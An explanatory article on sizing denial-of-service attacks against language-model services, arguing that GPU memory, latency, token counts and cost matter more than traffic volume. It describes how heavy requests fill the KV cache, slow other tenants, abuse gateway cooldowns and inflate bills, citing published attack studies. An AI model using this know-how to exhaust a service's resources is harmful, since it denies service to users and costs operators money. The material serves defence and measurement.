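# Measuring denial-of-service attacks on AI services by GPU use, latency, tokens and cost

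## How attacks are sized by traffic, and how an AI service handles a request

A denial-of-service attack is a deliberate attempt to stop people from using a computer service, or to make the service too slow to be worth using. The attacker usually gives the service more work than it can handle. When the work comes from many machines at once, often hijacked ones, it is a distributed denial-of-service attack, or DDoS. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary entry *denial of service (DoS)* covers both outright blocking and "the delaying of time-critical operations", where time-critical may mean milliseconds or hours, depending on the service. Denial of service can therefore occur even when a service answers every request, if the answers come late enough to matter.

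Security companies and journalists nearly always report the size of an attack as a rate of traffic, in bits, packets or requests per second. These volume metrics suit ordinary websites fairly well but AI services much less well, because a language model may do hundreds or thousands of times more work for one request than for another. A resource-consumption attack exploits this difference by sending requests that each demand far more computation than an ordinary one, so a small amount of traffic can do as much damage as a much larger volume of ordinary requests. Measuring such an attack requires data on the GPUs (the processors that run the model), delays, the amount of text the model handles and the cost.

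### The three volume metrics

Bits per second measure how much data arrives. Packets per second measure how many pieces the data comes in, whatever their size. Requests per second measure how often somebody asks the service to do something, such as load a page or answer a question.

In *Exponential growth in DDoS attack volumes*, Menscher (2020) describes how Google matches each of these metrics to the resource that an attack exhausts. Bits exhaust network links, because a cable can carry only a limited amount of data. Packets exhaust network equipment, because a router must examine every packet, and a tiny packet takes about as much work as a large one. Menscher also puts DNS servers, which translate site names into network addresses, in this group. Requests exhaust application servers, which run a site's own code. An attack can therefore be large in one metric and modest in another. Cloudflare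 (2026), a company that filters traffic for a large part of the web, noted in its report on the first half of the year that attackers sometimes combine a high packet rate with low bandwidth to exploit weaknesses in network equipment.

Other schemes sort attacks by technique. CISA (2024), the US cybersecurity agency, divides them into volumetric attacks, which use up bandwidth, protocol attacks, which exploit weaknesses in network protocols, and application attacks, which target particular programs. This helps in choosing a defence, but Google's scheme is better for measurement because it uses the same unit for the attack and the victim's capacity. For example, an attack of 12 gigabits per second exceeds the capacity of a link that carries 10 gigabits per second.

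The largest attacks have become much larger by all three metrics. Salvador's *Bigger and badder* adds attacks that Cloudflare saw in 2023 and 2024 to Google's historical series.

| Volume metric | What it exhausts | Largest in Menscher's 2020 account | Largest in Salvador's series to 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per second | Network links | 2.5 trillion | 5.6 trillion |
| Packets per second | Network equipment | 690 million | 2.1 billion |
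| Requests per second | Application servers | 6 million | 201 million |

A high-volume attack does not necessarily cause much harm. A 2.5-terabit-per-second attack on Google in September 2017 had no impact because Google had the capacity to absorb it. Yet Cloudflare considers 100 megabits per second, which is 25,000 times less, enough to overwhelm a single server or website. A volume figure reported without the victim's capacity mostly describes the attacker's resources.

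The scheme also assumes that each unit takes about as much of the victim's resources as the next. This is true for bits on a link and nearly true for packets. It was always doubtful for requests, since a site does less work to send a stored picture than to search a database. For language models, the assumption mostly fails. Modular's *Key metrics for LLM inference*, a handbook from a company that makes model-serving software, warns that requests per second leave out the work behind each request, and gives the example of a short greeting compared with a long essay.

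### Attack sizes in 2026

Cloudflare (2026) counted 18.2 million network-layer attacks, which target links and equipment, in the third quarter of 2026, or about 8,200 an hour. About 98% stayed under 1 gigabit per second, and 96% ended within ten minutes. Only 251, or about one in 72,500, exceeded 1 terabit per second, down from 805 in the previous quarter.

The largest attacks still get the headlines. The Hacker News (2026) reported that a botnet (a network of hijacked devices) called Aisuru/Kimwolf set a record in November 2025 with a 35-second attack of 31.4 terabits per second. Few attack reports give all three metrics, but Cloudflare published them for the same botnet's campaign the following month. Those attacks averaged 4 terabits, 3 billion packets and 54 million requests per second.

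The quarterly figures cover traffic that Cloudflare's own systems recognised and blocked, and Cloudflare sells protection against such attacks. For the web layer, the company reports 14.4 trillion blocked requests but no number of attacks, so readers cannot add the web-layer and network-layer figures together. The report also gives 208% as the increase in short, small attacks in one place and in all network-layer attacks in another. Salvador points out that analysts struggle to tell where one attack stops and the next begins, since traffic may come in separate spikes and different layers of defence may react at different times. Salvador therefore considers duration a poor measure of how aggressive an attack is.

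These figures don't show how many of those 14.4 trillion requests went to AI services, or how much work they would have caused there. Following a single request through a language-model service shows why the amount of work matters.

### One request from arrival to last token

The request usually goes first to a gateway, a program that checks who sent it, applies that customer's limits and passes it to a server with a copy of the model. The server splits the text into tokens, the units a language model reads and writes, each about four characters of English. If the server is busy, the request waits in a queue.

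The next stage is prefill, in which the model processes the whole prompt before answering. In each layer, the model relates every token to the tokens before it, an operation called attention. To do this, it computes two sets of numbers for each token, a key and a value. The model uses these again for every token it writes, so the server keeps them in GPU memory, in the KV cache. Prefill ends when the model produces the first token of the answer.

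In the next phase, decode, the model generates the rest of the answer one token at a time, because each token depends on all the previous ones. At every step it reads through the cache, produces one token and adds that token's key and value to the cache. Most services stream the answer, sending each token or small group of tokens to the user as soon as the model produces it. Users therefore experience two kinds of delay, one before any text appears and another between successive pieces of text.

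Computation limits the speed of prefill, while memory bandwidth limits the speed of decode. The GPU must fetch the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, from its memory before it can calculate with them. During prefill, it applies each weight it fetches to many prompt tokens at once, so arithmetic takes up most of the time. During decode for a single user, it has to fetch all the weights again for each new token, so its arithmetic units are idle most of the time.

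Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, make this exact with the roofline model, a standard formula for the speed that a processor can reach:

speed ≤ min(P, B × I)

P is the processor's peak rate of arithmetic, B is its memory bandwidth, and I is the workload's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves. Bandwidth limits speed when I is below P/B, and arithmetic limits it when I is above P/B. A 16-bit weight takes up two bytes and needs one multiplication and one addition per token, so decode for one user has an intensity of about 1. On a modern data-centre GPU, arithmetic becomes the limit only when intensity reaches the hundreds.

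Serving one user at a time would therefore waste most of the GPU's capacity, so servers process many requests together. If fifty requests go through decode at the same time, the GPU fetches each weight once and uses it fifty times. Early systems ran a fixed batch and waited for its slowest request to finish before starting another. With continuous batching, the server updates the batch at every decode step, so a new request can join whenever another finishes.

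Batching has a limit that matters a good deal for attacks. Requests in a batch share the model's weights, but the GPU must read each request's KV cache separately. Patel and Singh conclude that attention during decode stays bandwidth-bound at any batch size. But the feed-forward layers, which hold most of the weights, become compute-bound when the batch is large, as it can be on a busy server.

The cache also takes up room. Li, Wang and Chen (2026), in *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy*, a survey of how serving systems manage it, give the size for one request as

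2 × L × H × D × S × b bytes

where L is the number of layers, H the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values), D the length of each key or value, S the number of tokens and b the bytes per number. The 2 is there because keys and values both need storing. For a model like Llama 3.1 70B, with 80 layers, 8 heads, a length of 128 and two bytes per number, this comes to 320 KiB per token. That is a lot of memory for about four characters of text. A hundred simultaneous requests of 32,000 tokens each would need about 1 TiB, far more than any single GPU has.

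Modern servers allocate this memory in small blocks as each answer grows, and free the blocks when the request ends. All the requests in the batch share the same pool of memory. When the pool runs out, new requests have to wait, or the server has to remove some requests from the batch that it has already started.

### An ordinary request and a heavy one

Two invented requests illustrate the difference. The ordinary one has 1,000 tokens of input, roughly a page and a half of text with a question about it, and 300 tokens of output, a couple of paragraphs. The heavy one has 100,000 tokens of input, roughly a book, and 10,000 tokens of output, a long report on that book. The figures below come from applying the survey's formulas to the 70-billion-parameter model just described.

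| | Ordinary request | Heavy request | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input tokens | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Output tokens | 300 | 10,000 | 33 |
| Size of the prompt as text | about 4 kB | about 400 kB | 100 |
| KV cache at the end | 0.4 GiB | 34 GiB | 85 |
| Cached tokens read during decode | 345,000 | 1.05 billion | 3,000 |

The explanation for the last row is that each decode step reads the prompt's cache plus everything generated so far. For S input tokens and T output tokens, Li and colleagues give the total over all steps as TS + T(T−1)/2. The first term multiplies input by output, so a request that is long at both ends takes far more work than you would expect from its token count. Prefill work also grows faster than prompt length. A prompt 100 times as long needs about 10,000 times as much attention work and 100 times as much of everything else, so the whole prefill takes between 100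 and 10,000 times as much work.

Suppose these requests run on a server with eight GPUs, each with 80 GB of memory and a memory bandwidth of 3 TB per second. The model's weights occupy 140 GB, which leaves about 500 GB for the cache, enough for about 1,170 ordinary requests at full length or 13 heavy ones. In both cases, a decode step on the full server takes about 25 milliseconds, counting only the time to read memory. Each step produces one token per request, so the server generates 1,170 tokens per step when full of ordinary requests and 13 when full of heavy ones.

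The heavy request also holds its memory for longer. If each request ran alone on this server, again counting only memory reads, the ordinary one would finish decode in under two seconds and the heavy one in a little over a minute. The heavy request therefore holds 85 times as much memory as the ordinary one, for about 40 times as long.

Real systems will differ from these numbers, and their figures will usually be lower. *Efficient Agentic LLM Serving over SSD-based Sparse KV Storage* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes sparse attention, in which each token attends to only some of the earlier ones; DeepSeek-V4 and the GLM-5 series both use it. Other designs compress the keys and values. Patel and Singh estimate that one of them, multi-head latent attention, saves roughly a factor of ten compared with the original form of attention. The 70-billion model above already uses a method with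 a smaller saving. A server can also keep the cache of an earlier prompt and reuse it when a new prompt starts with the same text, which removes most of the prefill. The heavy request here assumes that all 100,000 tokens are new to the server, so it cannot reuse a cache.

Heavy requests can also come from legitimate users. He and colleagues examined three sets of records from AI agents, programs in which a model works through a task in many rounds and carries a growing history along. The median histories were 77,000, 131,000 and 70,000 tokens, so an input of 100,000 tokens is unremarkable for an agent. The agents' outputs were short, with medians of a few hundred tokens and 99th percentiles no higher than about 1,100. The median round added only one or two thousand new tokens, so the server could reuse the cache for nearly all the rest. A request with 100,000 uncached tokens and 10,000 tokens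 of output would stand out against this traffic, but it might still come from someone with a long document and a demanding question. Models that generate reasoning tokens, which they produce while working towards an answer, can also produce very long outputs on legitimate problems.

### Who gets hurt

A denial-of-service attack on a website usually has one victim, the site's owner, besides the visitors who cannot get in. An AI service tends to have at least three parties that can each lose something different.

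The model provider runs the GPUs, so an attack uses up capacity it could have sold or given to other users. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested such an attack on a private server with 16 accelerators (chips that do the job of GPUs). Five attack requests a minute raised response times up to 100-fold and cut throughput to as little as 1% of normal. Those are worst cases on one modest installation. A large provider can spread such requests over many more machines, but a company that runs an open model on its own hardware is in much the same position as the operator of that test server.

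A business that builds on a provider's service is more exposed to cost than to slowness. Suppose a shop puts a chatbot on its website and pays the provider by the token. An attacker who sends the chatbot heavy requests runs up the shop's bill, while to the provider the shop looks like a paying customer whose usage is rising. This kind of attack is called denial of wallet. The shop may also reach its usage limit, and then its customers get error messages even though the provider's machines are working normally.

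The other tenants are customers who share a serving system with the attacker or the attacker's victim, and they may never learn of the attack. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* (2026) describes an attack aimed at these tenants, on a server running the open-source program vLLM with a single pool of cache memory and no quota for each tenant. Continuous batching does not isolate tenants from one another in that setting. According to the paper, strict quotas, fairer queues and hard caps on length would each weaken the attack, so the risk to tenants depends heavily on how the provider has set up the server.

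Tenants can lose service even without extra load on the GPUs. *Cooldown Landmines* (2026) tested LiteLLM, a gateway program that temporarily stops sending traffic to a model server after failures. Tenants shared one record of those failures, so one tenant's failed requests could make the gateway divert other tenants from working servers. In one set of runs, the gateway sent 54 of a victim's 60 requests to a fallback after the original server had recovered. With a separate record for each tenant, that number fell to zero. In one of the attacks, the requests that triggered the pause never reached a model, so a GPU monitor would not have shown them.

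Common security terms usually do not separate these harms. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, from a widely used list of security risks, groups denial of service, economic losses, model theft and degraded service under one heading. (According to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*, the 2026 edition ranks the risk sixth, up from tenth in 2025.) A single heading is reasonable for a list of weaknesses, since the same missing limit can allow all of these harms, but it is less useful for measuring an attack, because the provider, the business and other tenants can see different things. The provider can measure the load and memory use of its GPUs. The business normally cannot, so it has to use response times, token counts and its bill. Another tenant may see only slow answers and errors.

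## Testing what traffic volume shows about an attack on an AI service

The argument against sizing these attacks by traffic goes like this:

1. A traffic figure is a good measure of an attack if harm rises with traffic.
2. Harm rises with traffic if every request costs the victim about the same.
3. Requests to a language model differ enormously in cost.
4. So traffic figures are a poor measure of an attack on a language model.

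Even if requests differ enormously in the resources they use, harm can still rise with traffic as long as the mix of light and heavy requests stays the same. The mix is roughly stable for most services on most days, so an operator who knows the average resource use per request can plan capacity quite well by counting requests. The argument against using traffic volume to measure harm therefore also has to assume that the attacker can choose the mix. This is true almost by definition for a resource-consumption attack, so a traffic figure can work well for years and then fail during an attack.

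### Does harm rise with traffic?

Once an attack fills a network link, anyone who knows the link's capacity can estimate the damage from the traffic volume. For example, a link that receives 20% more traffic than it can carry loses about a sixth of that traffic.

Service on a language-model server also collapses at some point, but that point can depend on memory rather than traffic. *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service* reports tests on a single 48 GB GPU running Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model. Even when 50–75% of requests were attacks that produced very long answers, other users waited only 3–5.7% longer for their first token, and the time between tokens rose by about 5 milliseconds, or 7%. Attacks that filled the KV cache did far more harm, with the worst delays to the first token ranging from 75 to 742 times normal.

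The number of hostile requests mattered much less than whether the server's memory was full, which counts against using traffic volume to measure an attack. Expensive requests don't always hurt other users, because a server with spare memory can absorb many of them, although someone still has to pay for the GPU time.

### Equal traffic, unequal work

Security researchers knew long before language models that the same volume of traffic could cause very different amounts of work. Crosby and Wallach (2003), in *Denial of Service via Algorithmic Complexity Attacks*, studied programs that store data in hash tables. A hash table spreads its items over many short lists so that the program can find any item quickly. If all the items land in the same list, the program has to search that one long list for each item, and the work for n items grows with n² instead of n. An algorithmic complexity attack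 supplies data that triggers this worst case.

In their cleanest experiment, Crosby and Wallach loaded the same file of about 90,000 short strings into two versions of the programming language Perl. One version took less than two seconds, and the other took 6,506 seconds, or nearly two hours. Because both versions received identical input, no measure of traffic could have explained the difference.

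They also attacked Bro, a program that watches a network for intruders. Their test machine could normally process about 1,200 packets per second, but only 24 per second of the attack packets. When they sent those packets over a network, Bro lost a large share of its incoming traffic:

| Attack traffic | Packets lost |
|---|---|
| 16 kilobits per second | 31% |
| 16 kilobits per second, in a different sequence | 71% |
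| 64 kilobits per second | 75% |
| 160 kilobits per second | 78% |

Changing the sequence more than doubled the loss without adding any traffic. An ordinary flood would have needed about 400 kilobits per second just to reach Bro's normal limit. The losses also came in cycles, which an average such as 71% hides. Bro fell behind, the operating system dropped nearly everything until Bro caught up, and then the backlog began to grow again.

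Squid, a program that stores copies of web pages, was affected less. It took 14.57 minutes instead of 10.55 to handle about 143,000 addresses, an extra 1.7 milliseconds per request, which hardly anyone would notice. The Bro experiment used a machine that was slow even for 2003, and Crosby and Wallach set Bro to look only for port scans. Their choice of measurements has lasted, though. They reported processor time, delay and lost packets alongside the traffic that caused them.

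In 2020, researchers extended the idea to neural networks with sponge examples, inputs that make a model use far more time and energy than other inputs of the same size. They measured running time and energy on real processors, and estimated energy on a simulated AI chip. Across several language tasks, sponge examples increased energy use by up to 26 times and running time by up to 30 times. In a test on Microsoft's Azure translation service, 50-character texts raised the response time from about 1 millisecond to as much as 6 seconds. Some of the translations were thousands of characters long.

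These figures are maximums, and the experiments handled one input at a time, so they show little about a modern server that batches many users' requests together. Timing was also unreliable, sometimes differing by a factor of ten between two servers with similar configurations. The attack raised energy use by only 1–3% on image classifiers, which do nearly the same calculations for every picture. When all requests need about the same amount of computation, an attacker gains little by choosing particular inputs, and the number of requests is a good measure of the load.

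Crosby and Wallach recommended preventing their attack with hash functions whose behaviour an attacker cannot predict. They distinguished work that takes a lot of computation only because of a poor algorithm from work that inherently requires it, such as some kinds of decryption. The computation needed for a long answer about a long document is mostly inherent, so language-model operators have no equally simple fix. They can still set limits, as some of the programs in the 2003 study did. The Apache web server, for example, accepted at most 100 header fields in a request, which kept the worst-case computation small.

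### Two loads with the same traffic

The heavy request described earlier contains 440 kB of input and output text, so one such request every second produces about 3.5 megabits per second (Mbps) of traffic, about as much as a single high-definition video stream.

Keeping up with that stream would take about 19 of the eight-GPU servers in the earlier example, or roughly 150 GPUs, not counting prefill. When one of these servers is full, a decode step takes about 25 milliseconds, so an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 250 seconds. If one request arrives every second, about 250 will be in progress at any moment, and each server has room for 13.

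The same 3.5 Mbps could instead carry about 85 of the ordinary requests per second. During decode, those 85 requests would read about 29 million cached tokens in total, while the single heavy request would read 1.05 billion, or 36 times as many. Counting prefill narrows the gap, because the two streams contain similar numbers of prompt tokens, but the loads would still be very unequal for the same traffic.

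Requests per second are an even worse measure of load. The ordinary stream has 85 requests per second and the heavy stream has one, so the lighter load appears 85 times larger. An attack doesn't need even one request per second, since five a minute were enough in the *ThinkTrap* tests.

An operator could divide the two metrics to get bytes per request. This would help here, since 440 kB stands out against about 5 kB. But it would miss a short question that leads to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens if the service hides those tokens, because they are never sent over the network. It would also mislead for images, since a one-megabyte photograph may become only about a thousand tokens and so uses far more bandwidth than text that causes the same amount of work.

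Two prompts of the same size can take different amounts of time to process. According to the IETF's *LLM Benchmarking Methodology* (2026), a draft from the body that develops internet standards, response time depends on input length, output length, the state of the cache and the number of other requests in progress. Only the lengths can be estimated from the traffic, and not reliably. Akamai (2026), a cloud company, overloaded its own model server with 32 simultaneous prompts, which by the same conversion contained only about half a megabyte of text. The waits were about 55 seconds, and there were no errors.

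Strict length limits would restore much of the value of counting requests. If a service accepts at most 500 tokens and returns a one-word label, its requests all use nearly the same amount of compute. A general chatbot or coding agent cannot have limits that tight without turning away people who need it to read long documents.

### A day of DeepSeek's traffic

Repeating the calculation for a real service helps because the invented requests could be unrepresentative. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, disclosed that its service handled 608 billion input tokens and 168 billion output tokens in the 24 hours to noon, Beijing time, on 28 February 2025. It used an average of 226.75 servers with eight GPUs each, or about 1,800 GPUs. Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces the figures, which cover the website, the app and the API (the interface for other companies' software).

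The conversion to traffic is

bits per second = tokens × bytes per token × 8 ÷ 86,400

where 86,400 is the number of seconds in a day.

| | Tokens per second | Bytes per token | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input, raw text | 7.0 million | 4 | 225 Mbps |
| Output, raw text | 1.9 million | 4 | 62 Mbps |
| Output, streamed one token at a time | 1.9 million | 300 (assumed) | 4,700 Mbps |

The raw text for the entire service comes to about 290 megabits per second, which is less than many home internet connections can carry. That is about 160 kilobits per second per GPU. The record attack, at 31.4 terabits per second, was about 110,000 times the service's total.

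Several things could shift the estimate. Four bytes per token is a rule of thumb for English, but many of DeepSeek's users write in Chinese, where a character usually takes three bytes. Some input tokens probably never crossed the internet that day, because a chat service's server can add its own instructions and the earlier part of a conversation. The figure is also a daily average, so traffic at busy times must have been higher.

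Streaming makes a much bigger difference. If a service sends each token in its own message, it has to wrap those few bytes of text in formatting, identifiers and network headers. DeepSeek's figures do not include the size of such a message, so the 300 bytes in the table are an assumption. At that size, the output traffic is 4.7 gigabits per second (Gbps), 75 times the raw text. It would be about 1.6 Gbps with 100-byte messages and about 7.8 Gbps with 500-byte messages.

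A large AI service's traffic depends heavily on how the server packages tokens into messages, so it isn't necessarily small. DeepSeek's total could be 290 Mbps or nearly 5 Gbps for the same questions and answers, with the GPUs doing the same work. Putting ten tokens in each message would remove most of the extra traffic.

According to the disclosure, DeepSeek also reused cached work from earlier prompts for 342 billion of the input tokens, or 56%. Its list price for a cached token was about a quarter of the price for a new one. An attacker who sent only new text could therefore cause considerably more prefill work than ordinary users did with the same amount of input traffic.

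Tests on other hardware give a similar ratio of text to computation. In LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025), each server with eight H100 GPUs handled 52,300 input tokens and 22,300 output tokens per second, which is about 1.7 Mbps of raw text in and 0.7 Mbps out. A 10-gigabit link could carry the incoming text for nearly 6,000 such servers. vLLM's developers report 2,200 tokens per second for each H200, a newer GPU, or about 0.07 Mbps of text.

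### The attacks on DeepSeek in January 2025

None of this protects an AI service from an ordinary flood. DeepSeek suffered several in January 2025, as its R1 model was making it famous. The security company NSFOCUS recorded two waves against the chat system, on 20 and 25 January, and three against the API between 25 and 27 January. NSFOCUS's *The Undercurrent Behind the Rise of DeepSeek* (2025) describes them as mainly reflection attacks. The attacker sends small queries to other people's servers, forging the victim's address as the sender's, and the servers send much larger replies to the victim. The waves against the API lasted 35 minutes on average, and those against the chat system more than an hour. When DeepSeek moved its services to a new network address on 28 January, the attackers targeted the new address.

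According to XLab, another Chinese security firm, reflection attacks dominated from 20 to 26 January (Global Times, *DeepSeek faces surging cyberattacks, US IPs among thousands targeting Chinese AI start-up*, 2025). On 27 and 28 January the attackers switched mainly to HTTP requests, the kind a web browser sends, and relayed them through other machines to imitate normal users. XLab considered these much harder to defend against, since reflected traffic is relatively easy to recognise and discard. Two botnets joined the attack on 30 January, according to Global Times' *Cyberattacks against DeepSeek escalate with botnets joining, command surging over 100 times* (2025). The hundredfold increase in that headline is in the number of attack commands, which does not measure traffic.

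NSFOCUS still reported reflection attacks on 27 and 28 January, whereas XLab saw mostly HTTP requests on those days. Both could be right, because each firm can observe only part of the internet. Neither account gives a size in bits, packets or requests per second, or shows how many of the HTTP requests reached a model.

This makes it hard to tell what brought the service down. DeepSeek blamed "large-scale malicious attacks" and restricted new registrations, but TechTarget (2025) reported that it did not specify the kind of attack. The disruption lasted several days, which floods of half an hour or an hour do not easily explain on their own. The HTTP requests may have done more damage, as may the rush of new users at a time when DeepSeek's app ranked above ChatGPT on Apple's chart of free apps. Traffic figures would have helped to show whether the network links were full, and records of GPU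 load and token counts would have helped to identify other causes.

### Where traffic figures are still the right measure

Attacks of this kind continued after those on DeepSeek. *Cloudflare's 2025 Q3 DDoS threat report* (Yoachimik and Pacheco, 2025) found that HTTP attack traffic against generative AI companies rose by as much as 347% in September 2025 compared with the month before. That figure is the highest spike in a sample of leading services that the report does not name, and nobody can convert it into requests per second without the starting level. It is decent evidence that attackers had become more interested in AI companies, but it does not show how much GPU time they used up.

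Volume metrics remain the right choice for everything in front of the model. Bits and packets per second suit an AI company's network links and routers as well as any other company's. Requests per second suit the web pages, the registration and login systems, and the gateway, which do a fairly similar amount of work for each request. These parts matter a great deal, since DeepSeek had to restrict registration, and XLab also saw many attempts to guess passwords, which put load on the login system without necessarily involving a model.

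An AI company may have special reason to worry about plain floods. Its legitimate text uses so little bandwidth that it could reasonably buy modest network links for a very expensive set of GPUs. Cloudflare estimates that 100 Gbps can take most unprotected data centres offline. An attack of that size would be 20 times DeepSeek's estimated traffic, even including streaming overhead. If it saturated the network links, customers could not reach the 1,800 GPUs.

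A simple count of requests is useful for estimating load only up to the gateway. The gateway can reject requests with invalid credentials using little compute, so a million rejected requests may do less harm than a hundred accepted ones. An operator who counts accepted and rejected requests separately can at least tell how much of an attack reached the model.

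## Measuring latency to decide when service has been denied

Counting the requests that reach a model does not show whether they kept anyone else from getting an answer. Researchers had the same problem with ordinary network attacks. In *Accurately Measuring Denial of Service in Simulation and Testbed Experiments*, Mirkovic, Hussain and colleagues examined earlier measures, such as the share of packets lost, throughput (the amount of data delivered per second) and the share of a network link that the attack occupied. They argued that none of these shows whether users lost service, because the same figure means different things for different applications. Losing 10% of its packets ruins an internet phone call but hardly affects DNS lookups. Some of the measures can also give a bad defence a good score. A defence that discards all the attack traffic and 90% of the legitimate traffic gets a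 perfect score for resource use, since everything left on the link is legitimate.

Their experiments on a test network support the argument, because nobody could have predicted the failures from link utilisation. When a flood took up 80% of a link's capacity, every phone call across the link failed, along with about half the messages on a text-chat system and 8–20% of web requests. A different attack used only 18% of the link, yet every web request failed until the researchers switched on a defence.

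### Counting failed tasks

Mirkovic and colleagues proposed an alternative based on what the user was trying to do. They divide the traffic between a user's computer and a server into tasks, such as loading a page or making a call. Each kind of application has its own quality thresholds, and a task fails if it misses any of them. Their main measure is the percentage of tasks that fail during the attack.

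| Application | A task succeeds if |
|---|---|
| Web page | no wait for data reaches 4 seconds, and the page finishes within 60 seconds |
| DNS lookup | the answer arrives within 4 seconds |
| File download | no wait for data reaches 10 seconds, and the total is under three times the normal time |
| Phone call | sound arrives within 150 milliseconds, with under 3% loss and little variation in delay |
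| Email between servers | it arrives within 4 hours |

Most of the thresholds come from telecommunications standards and research on what people will tolerate. Under these thresholds, a page that takes two minutes to load counts as a failure, whereas some earlier researchers counted any task that finished as a success, however late.

The measured failure rate also depends on how much activity counts as one task. *Towards User-Centric Metrics for Denial-Of-Service Measurement* (2007), an earlier paper by Mirkovic and colleagues, gives the example of a user who downloads 100 files in one session and loses the last one. The failure rate is 100% if the whole session counts as one task, but 1% if each file does.

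The percentage of requests that fail understates an attack's effect on programs that send a request only after the previous one has finished, because slowing these programs down also makes them send fewer requests. Suppose such a program normally completes a request every 10 seconds, or 60 in ten minutes. During an attack, 30 requests finish in the usual 10 seconds and five hang for a minute each before failing. Only five of the 35 requests failed, or 14%, but the program completed half as many requests as usual.

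Mirkovic and colleagues correct for this by dividing by the number of tasks expected without the attack:

failed share = 1 − S/E

S is the number of tasks that succeeded during the attack, and E is the number that the application would have started in the same time without the attack. In the example, the failed share is 1 − 30/60, or 50%. A researcher can find E by running the same test without the attack. The operator of a live service has to estimate E, perhaps from the same hour in previous weeks, and any error in the estimate carries over to the failed share.

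To see whether the thresholds matched people's experience, Mirkovic and colleagues asked 101 people to browse copies of Wikipedia pages and rate how well each one loaded. Most used the server while it was under intermittent attack. The measure matched users' judgments of whether a page load was acceptable in 90% of 808 ratings, but users rated only 167 loads unacceptable, so counting every load as a success would have matched 79% of the ratings. Many of the mismatches involved a picture that loaded late or not at all, which some users didn't mind. The researchers knew of no earlier measure that anyone had compared with users' opinions.

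### Where the clocks start and stop

Language models need their own thresholds. In a chat, the natural task is one question and its complete answer, while for an agent or a batch job it is the whole job. People will accept a long total time for a streamed answer, as they do for a web page that loads in parts, if something arrives early and more keeps arriving. An operator therefore has to measure both the wait before the answer starts and the pace at which it arrives.

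Gaikwad (2026), in *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving*, offers exact definitions. The document is one researcher's proposal and not an agreed standard, but its formulas match common practice. For an answer of N tokens, let t₀ be the moment when the user's program sends the request, t₁ the moment when it receives the first token, and t₂ the moment when it receives the last one. Then:

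- time to first token = t₁ − t₀
- time per output token = (t₂ − t₁) ÷ (N − 1)
- total time = t₂ − t₀

The second formula divides by N − 1 because its timing starts after the first token arrives. A 301-token answer that begins after half a second and continues at 40 milliseconds per token takes 12.5 seconds in total. At 50 milliseconds per token, text appears at about 900 words per minute, much faster than people usually read.

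These clocks run on the user's side, so time to first token includes the network, the gateway's checks, any time in the queue and prefill. An operator who starts the clock when the request reaches the model server will measure a shorter time and miss any delay at the gateway. Gaikwad requires anyone who reports a delay to say where they measured it.

Even "first token" is ambiguous for a model that reasons before it answers. If the service streams its reasoning, time to first token ends at the first reasoning token, perhaps long before the answer begins. NVIDIA's *AIPerf Metrics Reference*, the manual for a program that tests model servers, therefore defines a separate measure, the time to the first token that is not part of the reasoning. If the service hides its reasoning, the user just sees a long wait. If it does not stream, time to first token equals total time.

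According to the manual, dividing by N − 1 also underestimates the time per output token when a server sends several tokens in the first piece of text. A program can correct for this if the server reports how many tokens each piece contains.

An average over the whole answer can also hide a long interruption. Suppose an answer has 500 tokens, with gaps of 40 milliseconds between them except for one gap of 20 seconds. The time per output token averages 80 milliseconds, which looks fine, although the user saw no new text for 20 seconds. Gaikwad recommends recording the longest pause as well. This is useful during an attack because a server that runs short of memory may remove a half-finished request from the batch and resume it later.

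An operator can summarise the delays of all requests with the p99, the value that 99% of them stay at or below. For 1,000 requests, the p99 is the 990th delay when they are sorted from shortest to longest. Gaikwad advises against calculating a p99 from fewer than 1,000 requests, and even with 1,000, only ten lie above it.

Goodput counts the requests that were good enough:

goodput = requests that finished and met every objective ÷ length of the measurement period

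This measure is close to Mirkovic's, but it uses successes per second instead of a percentage of failures. To calculate it, the operator needs limits that apply to individual requests, such as a first token within 10 seconds. An objective such as "p99 below 10 seconds" describes the service over a whole period, so the operator can't use it to decide whether a particular request succeeded.

### Choosing thresholds for chat, batch work and agents

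Guidelines for computer interfaces have long held that people keep their train of thought through a delay of about 1 second and their attention on the task for about 10. Tan, Messerschmidt and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction*, tested whether this holds for chatbots by giving 240 people writing or advice tasks and a chatbot that took 2, 9 or 20 seconds to begin each answer. The delay made no clear difference to how people used the chatbot. Those who waited only 2 seconds rated the answers as less thoughtful and less useful than the others did, apparently because people took a longer wait as a sign of careful thinking. But some of those with long waits became frustrated or doubted that the system was reliable.

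A wait of 10 or even 20 seconds is therefore not necessarily a denial of service in a text chat. But the participants had agreed to finish three tasks, and their delay was the same every time. Someone whose assistant normally answers in a second might well give up after 20 seconds.

People are less patient in spoken conversation. In *Mitigating Response Delays in Free-Form Conversations with LLM-powered Intelligent Virtual Agents* (2025), 31 of 54 participants preferred the virtual characters that replied after 1.5 seconds, and 33 disliked those that took 6.5 seconds.

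The normal delay also depends on how much reasoning the user asks for. *Feedback Indices to Evaluate LLM Responses to Rebuttals* (2026) gives median times to first token for OpenAI's GPT-5 of 1–2 seconds with minimal reasoning and 22–53 seconds with high reasoning. A 10-second limit would count most high-reasoning requests as failures on a normal day, while a 60-second limit would miss a thirtyfold slowdown at the minimal setting. Mirkovic's rule for file downloads, which allows up to three times the normal duration, suits this case better than a fixed limit.

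For batch work, nobody is watching the text appear, so only the total time matters. The threshold is the time by which somebody needs the results, as with the four-hour limit for email. An attack that delays the end of an overnight job from 2 a.m. to 5 a.m. hasn't denied service if people need the results at 9 a.m., though it may have used a lot of GPU time.

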